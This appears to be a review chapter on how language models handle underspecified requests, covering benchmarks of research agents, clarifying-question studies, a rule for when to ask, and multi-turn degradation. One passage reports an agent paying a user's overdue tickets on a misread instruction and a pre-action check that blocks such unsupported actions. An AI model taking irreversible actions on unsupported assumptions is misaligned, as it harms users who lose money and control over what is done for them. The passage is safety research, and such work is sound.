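The rows cover somewhat different sets of questions, because preferences can only be removed from questions that state them, and only 27 of the ResearchQA questions did. On the other two benchmarks, removing every kind of detail lowered scores by 26 to 53% and by 40 to 45%. Removing only one kind lowered scores much less, and on ScholarQA-Bench seven of the nine resulting changes could have been due to chance.

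The bottom row is an extreme case because the team told the rewriting model to remove *all* the important details, while most of the real first questions lacked only one kind of detail. The middle rows are a better guide to ordinary use, and they show a loss of roughly 10 to 30% on ResearchQA.

### A well-sourced answer to another question

*Citation precision* is the share of cited documents that support the claims they accompany. Wen and colleagues measured it for two of the agents, because Tongyi's answers had no explicit citations. With all three kinds of detail removed from the question, DR Tulu's precision went from 50.5% to 50.9% and GPT-5.4's from 70.9% to 68.8%. Neither change was statistically significant.

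Precision can hold steady while coverage falls sharply because precision compares each claim only with its source, not with what the user needs. DR Tulu's answer scored 0.83 on a complete question about the benefits and safety of inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after tonsil surgery. When the question left out the tonsil surgery, the agent wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and the score fell to 0.42. A surgeon could find every citation in the second report sound and still get little help with a tonsil surgery patient.

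Wen and colleagues conclude that omissions don't cause more hallucination, meaning invented or unsupported statements. Their evidence covers only claims with citations. Sourcing for those claims got no worse when the question left things out, but about half of DR Tulu's citations failed to support the claim even when the question was complete.

When the question gave less information, the agents took a smaller share of their search terms from it and generally used more terms that appeared neither there nor in anything they had retrieved. Wen and colleagues think these terms probably came from what the models had learned in training. The agents also jumped between aspects of a topic more often and narrowed their searches less. They found more new documents but did not use them more in later searches.

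The agents seldom showed any sign of noticing that details were missing. On ResearchQA questions stripped of all three kinds of detail, GPT-5.4 showed no sign in 74% of runs, DR Tulu in 87% and Tongyi in 93%. GPT-5.4 asked the user for clarification in 18% of these runs, and the other two did so in about 1% or less. When only one kind of detail was missing, no agent asked in more than 10% of runs on any benchmark.

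DR Tulu did better on DeepResearch Bench, where it stated an assumption in about half of its runs on the most damaged questions. But across the agents, runs with a stated assumption usually lost more marks than runs where the agent noticed nothing, most likely because the agents noticed the worst gaps and missed the milder ones. Nothing in their instructions suggested that a question might be incomplete. Wen and colleagues didn't test closed commercial research products, which may behave differently.

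### Questions that rely on a picture

A photograph may help supply missing context, since the user can show something without knowing its name. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), by Dasol Choi, Guijin Son and colleagues, tests how well this works. The team collected 653 questions with images from Korean online forums and paired each with a fuller version. For instance, "How do I remove this?" became a question about removing the metal fitting left by a white ceiling hook. A language model wrote the fuller versions using web search, and three people checked them.

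All six models that answered both versions scored higher with the fuller wording. GPT-5 rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano from 21.2% to 43.0%. Web search also helped, but GPT-5 scored 55.6% on the original questions with search, less than it scored on the fuller questions without search. A question like "How do I do this?" contains nothing specific to search for. In a pilot with 100 English questions, the fuller wording raised scores by only 3 to 7 percentage points.

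Some of the gain comes from information that users could not have typed. The rewriting model described the image in words and looked up names, so it did some of the recognising that the tested models would otherwise have had to do. In one case it named the game shown in a screenshot. The player presumably knew that name, but the person with the leftover ceiling fitting may not have known what the fitting was called. Choi's team had also discarded questions that strong models found easy, so the gains apply to hard questions. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can fail to make good use of context that is in an image.

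### What models fill in, and why longer prompts can fail

Models do fill many gaps correctly. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how many, for prompts that developers build into products such as a travel adviser. They assembled 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They wrote prompts that each stated 10 of the 20 requirements and checked the outputs against all 20.

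The study counted a model as having guessed an unstated requirement if it met that requirement at least 98% of the time, which happened in 41.1% of cases. Models were best at guessing requirements about format (70.7%), such as starting with a summary. They guessed only 22.9% of conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations, such as a travel adviser mentioning visas for trips abroad. The reasoning model o3-mini guessed about a fifth more often than the weakest of the three models tested, so users may need to spell out less for better models.

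Developers can't count on the model's guesses, though. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for output that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version. Changing the rest of the prompt also caused more than twice as much variation in performance on unstated requirements as on stated ones. This is a problem for the developer of the travel adviser, which has to mention visas every time. Yang and colleagues point out that it is less of a problem for someone with a single task, like the toast, which only has to come out well once.

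Users can state every requirement, but models meet each one less often when a prompt contains many. When a prompt contained one requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average, and the smaller Llama 3.3 met each one 79.7% of the time. If the misses were independent, a rate of 85% would mean that fewer than one output in twenty satisfied all 19.

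Some of the requirements conflicted, such as making a description easy to skim while following other rules about its format. In other cases the team found no obvious conflict, and the model overlooked one instruction among many. GPT-4o almost stopped using analogies and examples, and its accuracy on that requirement fell by 81.3%. Newer models may handle longer lists, but any reader would have trouble with contradictory requirements.

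Yang and colleagues also tried having software choose which requirements to state. It searches for the combination that leads the model to meet the most requirements on average, including the unstated ones. For Llama 3.3, this shortened the 19-requirement prompts by more than 40% and raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on average. Most of that gain came from product descriptions, and accuracy on the other two tasks hardly changed. Still, much of the text in the long prompts evidently didn't help. The team also found that, without being told, models guessed 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts, so people often write down what the model would have done anyway.

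### Rewriting the request for Taylor's toast

A detail is worth typing if the model would probably get it wrong and the mistake would matter. In one example from Wen and colleagues, removing tonsil surgery from the question about bleeding led the agent to write about other patients. In another, removing "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema with the drug methotrexate did no harm, because the answer discussed moderate and severe cases anyway. Replacing specific terms with generic ones also had mixed effects. The score for a question about one species of fungus fell from 0.75 to 0.25 when the name became "a fungus". But the score for a question about treating the mineral zeolite with sodium hydroxide rose from 0.59 to 0.84 when the question mentioned only "a mineral adsorbent" and "a base", since the agent still wrote about the original materials. These are single answers,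 and another run might score differently.

The same test works for "Write a toast for Taylor". The middle column below is a judgement about what a typical chat model would do, not a measurement.

| Possible addition | What the model would probably do without it | Worth adding? |
|---|---|---|
| The user is giving the toast, at Taylor's retirement party | Guess the occasion, and perhaps the speaker | Yes |
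| The story of the flooded kitchen | Praise Taylor's hard work, or invent a story | Yes, since only the user can supply it |
| Taylor is dreading the last day at work | Congratulate Taylor on a well-earned rest | Yes, because the usual line is wrong here |
| Nothing about Taylor's first marriage | Leave it out, having never heard of it | Only if a story in the prompt touches on it |
| A warm tone, and a raised glass at the end | Do both anyway | No |

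A usable request might read: "Write a toast for me to give at my best friend Taylor's retirement party. Build it around the night my kitchen flooded and Taylor drove across town to help. Taylor is dreading the last day at work, so don't mention well-earned rest." The user should add whatever else they remember about that night, since the model is least able to guess those details.

The length of the speech affects how much the model has to make up. A five-minute speech is roughly 650 words, and the kitchen story takes four sentences. If the user asks for five minutes and supplies only that story, the model has to fill most of the toast with general praise or invented memories. The user can avoid this by adding a second story or asking for two minutes.

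## How the model settles what was left unsaid

The request for Taylor's toast now includes the flooded kitchen and rules out well-earned rest. The user still hasn't said how long or how funny the speech should be, or whether Taylor's family will be in the room. The model can guess these details or ask the user about them. Models mostly guess, partly because of how developers train them.

### Why the guess tends to be the commonest reading

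A language model first learns to predict text, so it picks up which replies usually follow which requests. Developers then refine it with *preference training*. Raters (people or other models) compare two replies to the same request, and the training makes replies like the preferred one more likely.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this second stage discourages questions. A rater normally sees the conversation only up to the reply, so they can judge a complete answer but can't see the benefit of a question, which would come a turn later. They may therefore prefer an answer that presumes too much. When developers settle disagreements between raters by majority vote, replies that suit a minority also lose.

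Suppose 100 people each ask for "a short toast". Sixty mean about a minute, 30 mean two or three sentences, and 10 mean about three minutes. A model that always writes a one-minute toast satisfies 60 people, more than any other single length would. If it picked a length at random in the same proportions, it would satisfy only 46 on average (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46). So always choosing the most common reading is sensible for a system that gets one attempt, but it fails the same 40 people every time.

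Regenerating the answer won't help much when the model has misread the request. Someone who wanted a two-sentence toast gets another one-minute toast with different jokes, and after the fourth they may conclude that this is all the model can do. Each attempt draws on the model's own interpretations of the request, and an interpretation that 30% of users intend may rarely come up. Anyone can see that a toast is too long, but a misreading in a computer program can stay hidden until the program goes wrong.

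### Ten programs with the same misreading

One exercise in a standard set of programming problems asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text, without specifying which values count. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number, whole or decimal, every time, but the exercise's author wanted the largest whole number.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, measured how often this happens. They used versions of the 378 short Python problems in MBPP+ that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote ten programs per problem. Two programs counted as the same reading of the problem if they gave the same output on every test input.

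All ten programs were equivalent in 50.3% to 73.0% of the problems, depending on the model and the kind of damage. Even when 25 programs were generated, all of them were equivalent in 23.8% to 61.6% of the problems. On average, the models varied their programs more when the description was damaged. But in at least half the cases, a user who tried the same request ten times would have seen no sign that it could be read another way.

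The single reading a model settles on may be what the user meant. But in 23% to 55% of the damaged problems, the programs all agreed and all failed the tests, compared with about 10% for the original descriptions. Contradictory descriptions did the most harm, but they are also the least fair test, because a human programmer couldn't reliably tell which of two conflicting demands the author would enforce.

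Ten matching answers are weaker evidence than they look. If another reading has a chance *p* of appearing in each answer, the chance that *k* answers all miss it is

*(1 − p)^k*.

If each answer has a 10% chance (*p*) of taking the other reading, ten answers will all miss it 35% of the time. Richter and Papadakis calculate that it would take about 300 programs per problem to be 95% confident that the chance of a new reading is below 1%.

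This also affects when systems ask questions, because some use disagreement to decide. ClarifyGPT writes several programs and asks a question only if they behave differently. Richter and Papadakis simulated this method with GPT-4.1-mini and a second model that played the user and knew the right program. On the ambiguous problems, the questions raised the success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% for the original descriptions. Across all the damaged problem sets, the method gave a wrong program without asking a question in 11% to 49.7% of cases. Some of the questions it did ask did not address the underlying problem. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the method asks about empty lists.

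### How often models ask, compared with people

The usual comparison with people comes from two studies of grounding, the process that Clark and Brennan described. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took conversations in which one person was giving emotional support, teaching English or asking for a donation. For each of that person's messages, GPT-3.5 wrote an alternative from the same conversation history. The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the person's to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement such as "I see".

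The people also rarely asked clarifying questions, which appeared in 3.8% of the teachers' messages and 3.1% of the supporters', compared with 0.6% and none of GPT-3.5's. Most of the gap therefore came from follow-ups and acknowledgements, which matter much more when comforting someone than when writing a toast.

The second study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), used records of real chats. It reports that language models were three times less likely than humans to clarify, but the humans in that comparison were the models' own users, who clarified in 6% of their turns while the models did so in 2%. Users may have more to clear up because they have just received a page of text. In a separate set of conversations where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in only 2% of turns.

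Human assistants asked clarifying questions about as rarely as the models, but their users corrected or reworded a request in about 7% of their turns, compared with about 23% for users of a model. The tasks differed, so the human assistants may have had easier requests. The models also gave far more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. A long reply that covers several readings of a request is another way to avoid asking, but the user then has to find the relevant part.

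The same team built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests in these chats. A model passes by asking a question when the request calls for one and answering directly when it doesn't. Models such as GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded correctly to 96% of the requests that needed no question but only about 2% of the rest. The labels are debatable because they come from a program that predicts whether the user will run into trouble, and its predictions were only moderately better than chance. "I need to remove a heart" plainly calls for a question. "What causes tailbone pain?" is also labeled as needing one, though many people would be happy with a list of causes.

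The 2023 study offers some support for the suspicion about raters. In UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that developers use for preference training, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. The longer the team trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on these preferences, the less its placement of questions and acknowledgements matched people's. Models that other researchers had trained on real human preferences used both less often after the training.

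### Models that can spot a gap and still answer

Perhaps models don't ask because they don't notice that anything is missing. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested this with 1,000 questions, 575 of which had more than one possible answer. The answer to "Who played Annie?", for instance, depends on whether the person means the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film. Ten models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered the questions and then, in a separate test, judged whether each one was ambiguous.

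Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous. But when answering, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often, though a passage about a 1982 film, for example, doesn't show that the user meant that film.

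The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Most models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their success came from overusing the label. The answering test instructed the models to answer, which did little to encourage questions. The models are also old, but the newer research agents that Wen and colleagues tested seldom asked either.

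Telling a model to ask more questions is a crude remedy. When the 2023 team instructed GPT-3.5 to ask questions where necessary, follow-up questions rose from 11% of its messages to 42%, well above the human supporters' 28%. The model also asked slightly more clarifying questions, but it did no better than chance at asking them where people had.

### Rewarding what happens after the question

If raters undervalue clarifying questions because they never see the next turn, developers could include that turn in the score. In the method Zhang and colleagues propose, a model asks a question, several simulated users who each mean something different reply, and the model answers each of them. The question is scored by the share of users who then get the right answer, and a direct answer by the share of users it suits. Ties go to the direct answer so that the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessary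 questions.

In the toast example, the one-minute toast would score 0.6. Asking "Do you want a few sentences, one minute or three?" would score 1 if the model then wrote each length correctly. An ordinary majority vote could well favor the one-minute toast over the question, because the toast already gives the 60 people who wanted a minute what they need.

Zhang and colleagues trained three small models this way and tested them on short factual questions. They measured success with F1, which compares the model's answers with those that different users expected. A version of Llama 3 that always asked a clarifying question scored 36.5 out of 100, compared with 30.9 when an ordinary preference model chose the clarifying questions and about 25 when there were none. Asking helped even when the original question had only one accepted answer. One possible reason is that the simulated user had access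 to the expected answer, so its reply could contain hints even though the team removed replies that gave the answer away.

The models had more trouble learning *when* to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choice. It was somewhat better at answering directly when its answer would be right, which is arguably the more useful skill.

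Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the idea to longer conversations. Their method values a reply by where the conversation is likely to end up:

The value of a reply is its average score over simulated continuations, where the score is success at the task plus the rated quality of the interaction, minus a penalty for length.

In each continuation, a language model plays a user whose goal is hidden from the model being trained. A question gets no immediate credit for completing the task, but it can get credit if it improves the continuations. To limit computation, training simulates only a few turns ahead.

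To test the method, the team had 201 paid online workers write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants: Llama 3.1, the same model with instructions to ask questions, or the model trained with CollabLLM. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. People who used it also finished 10.4% faster than those with plain Llama and 15.6% faster than those with the instructed version. By implication, people took about 6% longer with the instructed version than with plain Llama.

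Some users of the trained model said it made them think of things they hadn't considered, while others complained that it asked for information they had already given. The study required everyone to take at least eight turns, which suits an assistant built for long conversations. Someone who wanted one quick draft might have rated the three differently.

In a further test, which used questions about a passage of text, CollabLLM asked for clarification more often than GPT-4o, both when it was needed and when it wasn't. It asked about 52.8% of the ambiguous questions and 27.7% of the clear ones, compared with 15.4% and 4.4% for GPT-4o. If 100 of every 1,000 requests were ambiguous, CollabLLM would ask roughly 53 useful questions and 249 needless ones, while GPT-4o would ask roughly 15 useful questions and 40 needless ones. When most requests are clear, even a modest rate of asking about clear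 requests produces far more needless questions than useful ones.

### When the client has the answers

The case for asking the user questions is stronger when the task is large. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 100 programming tasks from real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client without limit. It then had to build the software without further help, and succeeded only if the result passed every test.

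| What the agent had to work from | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request alone | 6% | 5% |
| The request and answers from the client | 49% | 39% |
| All the requirements in writing | 75% | 71% |

For GPT-5.6 Luna, asking the client questions closed about 62% of the gap between the incomplete request and the full requirements. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, completed 67% of the tasks after questioning the client.

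The same models did much better with everything written down, so the bottom row shows what the agents' questions failed to bring out. Even when the client had fully explained a detail, the agents didn't always retain it correctly. They got 2.8% to 6.4% of these details wrong when Li and colleagues quizzed them about the requirements afterwards.

These results probably overstate how much asking questions would help an ordinary user. The agents had instructions to ask, the client had complete answers and unlimited patience, and another model checked each reply before the agent saw it. The tests also depended on details such as how to start the program and what form its output should take, so an agent that hadn't asked could build something sensible and still fail.

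The records of the original jobs are evidence that questions can come early. When clients revealed requirements after their first request, an average of 69% of those requirements appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. Nearly a third appeared later, when an agent that had asked all its questions at the start would already be working.

An agent can also ask too much at once. *ClarEval* (2026) measures whether coding agents find the missing requirements and how many turns they take, and it penalizes redundant questions. It argues that one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones. Most of the eleven agents it tested had no systematic way of clarifying a request.

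### When the user doesn't know either

Users can't fill some gaps in their requests because they don't know the missing facts. Suppose an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and its owner asks an agent to add a feature that retries the payment. The owner thinks the payments failed, but the shop's records show that most went through and only the confirmation was lost, so retrying would charge those customers twice. Asking the owner whether the first payment went through wouldn't reveal the problem, because the owner would say no.

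*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 64 programming and research tasks in which the simulated user is unaware of some requirements, or mistaken about them. The agent can work out these requirements from the project's files or by running experiments, and it can also ask the user. For each of eight leading models, the first-attempt completion rate was 53 to 67 percentage points lower than with full instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, for example, fell from 64.1% to 10.9%.

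The team deliberately made the tasks hard by never covering more than two of the five requirements in the starting instruction, so the fall is weak evidence about everyday requests. The team also examined 100 real coding sessions, and in 56% of them the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. The agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later additions from the project itself.

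Agents met more of the requirements when they were told to investigate the project and treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed than when they were told to follow it literally. So an agent can often look for the answer instead of guessing or asking. Asking a question that the files already answer wastes the user's time. If the user is mistaken, the agent should show them the evidence, such as payment records, before it asks what to do.

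### When a question is worth its cost

A simple rule brings these considerations together. The model should ask when

*chance of a wrong guess × cost of putting it right > cost of the question*.

When the model guesses wrong, the user has to notice the mistake and the work has to be done again. Asking first also takes effort, because the user has to read the question, answer it and wait for the model to continue. Shaikh and colleagues, in the 2025 study, suggest that models could decide when to ask by weighing these burdens, an approach they trace to Eric Horvitz's 1999 work on user interfaces.

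The table applies the rule to a toast and to an agent that will spend a day building a new website for a shop. All the numbers are invented, including the assumption that losing a day of the agent's work is as bad for the shop's owner as losing four hours of their own time.

| What the model doesn't know | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost of a wrong guess | Expected cost of guessing | Cost of asking | Better choice |
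|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long the toast should be | 40% | 1 minute | 24 seconds | 30 seconds | Guess |
| Which story the toast should tell | 90% | 4 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1 minute | Ask |
| Whether customers' old accounts must work on the new site, with the owner at their desk | 10% | 240 minutes | 24 minutes | 5 minutes | Ask |
| The same, with the owner asleep and the agent idle until morning | 10% | 240 minutes | 24 minutes | 245 minutes | Don't stop to ask |

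A question about the length of the toast is worth asking only if the guess is more than 50% likely to be wrong. For the website, with the owner at their desk, the threshold is just over 2%. The difference between these thresholds is useful because models are poor at estimating how likely they are to be wrong. Richter and Papadakis found that a model's answers can all agree and all be wrong. It is often easier to tell that a mistake would waste a day than to tell whether its probability is 5% or 15%, and either probability would justify a question about the website.

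The rule also assumes that asking would prevent the mistake. If there's only a 50% chance that the owner knows the answer and the agent uses it correctly, the benefit of asking is halved. Asking the shop owner who is wrong about the payments has no benefit.

Some mistakes can't be undone. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "handle" a request. The agent pays the user's overdue tickets, though the user might have wanted to reject the request or just hear about it. Redrafting a toast takes a minute, but the user may not be able to get the money back, so even a small chance of a misreading justifies asking first.

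She and colleagues built a check that runs before each action and looks for evidence for the action's assumptions in the request, the agent's earlier steps and the descriptions of its tools. If an assumption is unsupported, the check can block the action and ask the user. In one of their two tests, on simulated office tasks, the check missed 18.7% of misaligned actions, compared with 32.4% when a language model simply judged each action. It also interrupted 13.0% of the runs that were going well, compared with 31.2%. Better judgement about when to interrupt can therefore reduce both kinds of error.

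### The case for stating the guess

Every question takes some of the user's attention, and a model that asks about everything hands the planning back to the person who wanted help with it. Some users can't answer because they haven't decided, like the simulated users in Kim and colleagues' tests. Questions can also draw out private information that the task doesn't need, a risk noted in both grounding studies. For example, a model writing a toast doesn't need to ask why Taylor's first marriage ended.

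As a middle course, the model could guess and tell the user what it assumed, with one line above the toast: "This takes about a minute to read aloud. I can cut it to three sentences." The guess is as likely to be wrong as before, but the user can spot the problem at once and knows what to ask for. In terms of the rule, the line reduces the harm of a wrong guess and takes only a few seconds to read. The 60 people who wanted a minute also don't have to answer a question.

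When the possible answers are short, the model can give them all. Asked "Who played Annie?", it can name three actresses and their films in less time than it would take to ask which film the user means and get an answer. Producing three complete websites would be excessive, so this works only for small pieces of output or short samples of larger ones.

In longer work, if the agent waits until the end of the day to leave a note about old customer accounts, the owner reads it after the agent has built the wrong thing. The agent should state its assumptions in a plan before it starts, or ask about the few that would be hard to reverse and list the rest. If the owner is asleep, the agent can leave the question for the morning and work on pages that don't depend on the answer.

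There is little evidence from real users on whether stating assumptions works. The closest is the study of the spreadsheet assistant described earlier, in which seeing how the system had interpreted a request gave users only limited help. Wu and colleagues compared three assistants that asked questions in different ways, but none was designed to state its assumptions instead. A model can also state an assumption only if it detects that it is making one, which the research agents mentioned above seldom seemed to do.

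### What developers tell their models to do

Developers have published similar rules. The first version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), a document that sets out how its models should behave, tells the assistant to ask rather than guess when a request in a live conversation is notably unclear. By default, the assistant should not ask when its reply goes to a computer program, since there may be nobody to answer. The February 2025 version adds that the assistant should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording.

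The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models tells Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally and to attend to goals and standards that the user hasn't stated. It also says that on long tasks Claude carries out alone, where waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to ask questions while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse. Claude should take special care before doing anything destructive.

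## Correcting a misunderstanding over several turns

A wrong guess does little harm if one more message corrects it. Suppose the user had typed only "Write a toast for Taylor" and the model had written a minute of congratulations on a well-earned rest. The user replies that Taylor is dreading the last day at work. The model removes the word "rest" but still writes about the long mornings of golf ahead. The user then mentions the flooded kitchen, and the model inserts the story into a speech that is still mostly about golf. After four or five messages, the model has every fact a careful first request would have contained, but its toast may well be worse than the one that request would have produced.

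At each turn, a chat model normally receives the whole conversation as text, including its own earlier replies, and writes the next reply. The model therefore receives a one-line correction together with the several long drafts it wrote based on the misreading.

### One instruction, several messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured what happens when a model gets the same information over several messages instead of one. They took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces, which they call *shards*. One is a school arithmetic problem that asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give the hourly rate, the target of 60 and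 the melting rate.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It could see all the pieces and revealed at most one per turn, in its own words. The model under test could answer, ask a question or discuss the problem. Nobody told it that more information was coming. On tasks with a right answer, the conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the pieces ran out, so the model often had several attempts.

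Each model also received every instruction in two single-message versions, one with the original wording and one with all the pieces in a bulleted list. Scores with the list averaged 95.1% of those with the original wording, so splitting the instructions lost very little information.

The team tested 15 models on six tasks: Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, school arithmetic, captions for tables, and summaries of about 20 documents. They ran each version of each instruction ten times, producing more than 200,000 conversations. Each comparison covered one model on one task, and scores were lower with the split instruction in 87 of the 88 comparisons.

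Laban and colleagues give three figures for the size of the drop. The 39% in their abstract is a relative loss. Averaged over models and tasks, the split version kept 61% of the full-instruction score. The 25 points in their introduction are the difference between average scores of 90% and 65%, a relative loss of 28%. Those two averages can't cover all six tasks, because no model scored above 55 out of 100 on captions or 32 on summaries even with the full instruction. The caption of their opening diagram gives 35% without a calculation. The 39% is the easiest to check against the published scores, but it gives heavy weight to small changes in low scores. GPT-4o's fall from 23.9 to 10.6 on summaries counts as a loss of more than half.

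### Lost ability or lost consistency

The ten runs per instruction let the team separate what a model can do from how dependably it does it. They call the 90th percentile of the ten scores the model's *aptitude*, which is roughly its result when things go well. *Unreliability* is the distance between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

*A = P₉₀(S)* and *U = P₉₀(S) − P₁₀(S)*,

where *S* is the set of ten scores. Splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. A model's good and bad runs on the same split instruction were about 50 points apart.

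The definitions explain some of this contrast. On tasks marked right or wrong, two successes in ten runs are enough for a full aptitude score. If a model solves a problem ten times out of ten from the full instruction and twice out of ten from the pieces, its aptitude hasn't changed, and the whole loss counts as unreliability. The result is still useful to someone stuck in a bad conversation, because it means the model can often do the task on another try.

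Making the models less random didn't solve the problem. The lowest randomness setting cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the model got the full instruction at once, but unreliability stayed around 30 points when the instruction was split across messages. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. In a smaller test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both became much less reliable when the instruction was split into just two messages.

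### What goes wrong along the way

Laban and colleagues looked through the conversations for causes and proposed four. (Their introduction has a slightly different list, which counts wrong assumptions separately and omits the neglect of middle messages.)

Models answer too early. On programming and arithmetic problems, they scored an average of 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Some of that difference may come from problem difficulty, since the comparison mixes easy and hard problems.

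Models also build on their earlier attempts. When a request was split across several messages, final answers were typically 20% to 300% longer than when it came in a single message. Even correct Python functions were 27% longer, which suggests that models leave in material from abandoned guesses.

Models make less use of the middle of the conversation. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from the latest message, but only 8% were to documents from the second message and 8% to documents from the third.

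Long replies also lower scores, probably because they contain more assumptions. On five of the six tasks, when a model had several conversations about the same instruction, the ones with the longest replies scored lower than the ones with the shortest. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote replies about a third longer than the other models did, and their scores fell just as much.

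Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of the model's earlier replies more directly. They took finished conversations from the same set of tasks, kept the user's messages, replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. On tasks with a right answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Filler as long as the original replies worked about as well, so the benefit doesn't come simply from shortening the conversation.

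A model's earlier replies therefore often mislead it, but they can also help. Removing them raised scores on calls to software tools but lowered scores on programming, perhaps because a partly correct program is worth keeping. Across all models and tasks, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, which is about a seventh of what the models lost when requests were split across messages. Most of that loss must have other causes, such as difficulty combining details from separate messages.

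### When the user changes the request

The simulated user in these tests only adds information, but people also change their minds. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) added two kinds of change, *revise* and *switch*. Someone looking for a restaurant in New York might *reveal* that they are vegan, which only adds information, but they might also *revise* the location to Brooklyn or *switch* from finding a restaurant to booking a table.

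The team worked backwards from existing test problems so that each conversation would have a checkable answer. The last message completes the original problem, so its answer still applies. For the earlier messages, a language model invented wrong details for the user to correct and related tasks for the user to ask about first. Each conversation contained two changes of each kind, spread over up to seven messages. The table shows the percentage of problems solved from a single complete request and after the six changes.

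| Task (number of problems) | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (200) | 99.0 → 80.5 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 98.0 → 82.0 |
| Database queries (100) | 80 → 71 | 75 → 72 | 72 → 66 |
| Document search (100) | 65 → 57 | 51 → 40 | 49 → 34 |
| Software repair, SWE-Bench Verified (50) | 86 → 80 | 86 → 84 | 72 → 0 |

GPT 5.5's performance dropped most on the easiest task. It solved only three fewer of the 50 software repair problems, too small a difference to show that it coped worse. A repair agent can also inspect files and run tests, which may help it recover from a misunderstanding.

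GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all scored zero on software repair after the request changed. Tack and colleagues found that several agents, including GPT 5.1, had used all 100 tool calls they were allowed per message. They spent nearly all of these calls searching and reading files, and fewer than 4% running or editing anything. DeepSeek V3.2 kept its score of 76%, but it was allowed 200 calls. The zeros are therefore a poor measure of how well these models understood the changed request, though they do show that an agent can waste a lot of effort when a request changes.

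Switching tasks lowered accuracy the most. On school arithmetic, GPT 5.5 scored 96% with two added details, 97% with two revisions and 87.5% with two switches. In a separate test, GPT 5.1 had to state what the user currently wanted, and it was right 98% of the time after two additions, 96% after two revisions and 82% after two switches. Conversation length alone didn't lower accuracy. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0% in four-message conversations with one change of each kind, and 87.5% when the user repeated themselves for three more messages. When those extra messages made further changes instead, it scored 82.0%.

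Recent models seem to do better than older ones when the user merely adds details. GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on school arithmetic in Laban and colleagues' test, whereas GPT 5.5 lost only three points when Tack and colleagues' simulated user added two details. The comparison favors GPT 5.5, because it had fewer pieces of information to combine. On document search, GPT 5.5 fell from 65% to 46% when the user added two details.

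Li and colleagues' comparison is fairer because they gave old and new models the same split instructions. GPT-4o lost 19.3 points on average across the six tasks, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7. The drop is smaller in the newer models but hasn't disappeared. Neither team tested GPT-6 Astra or its successors, which may have reduced it further. A high score on complete requests also doesn't reliably predict how well a model does in conversation. Grok 4.5 had the best single-message score of the five models but lost more points than Luna. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that look up documents before answering, with the drop persisting despite their access to documents.

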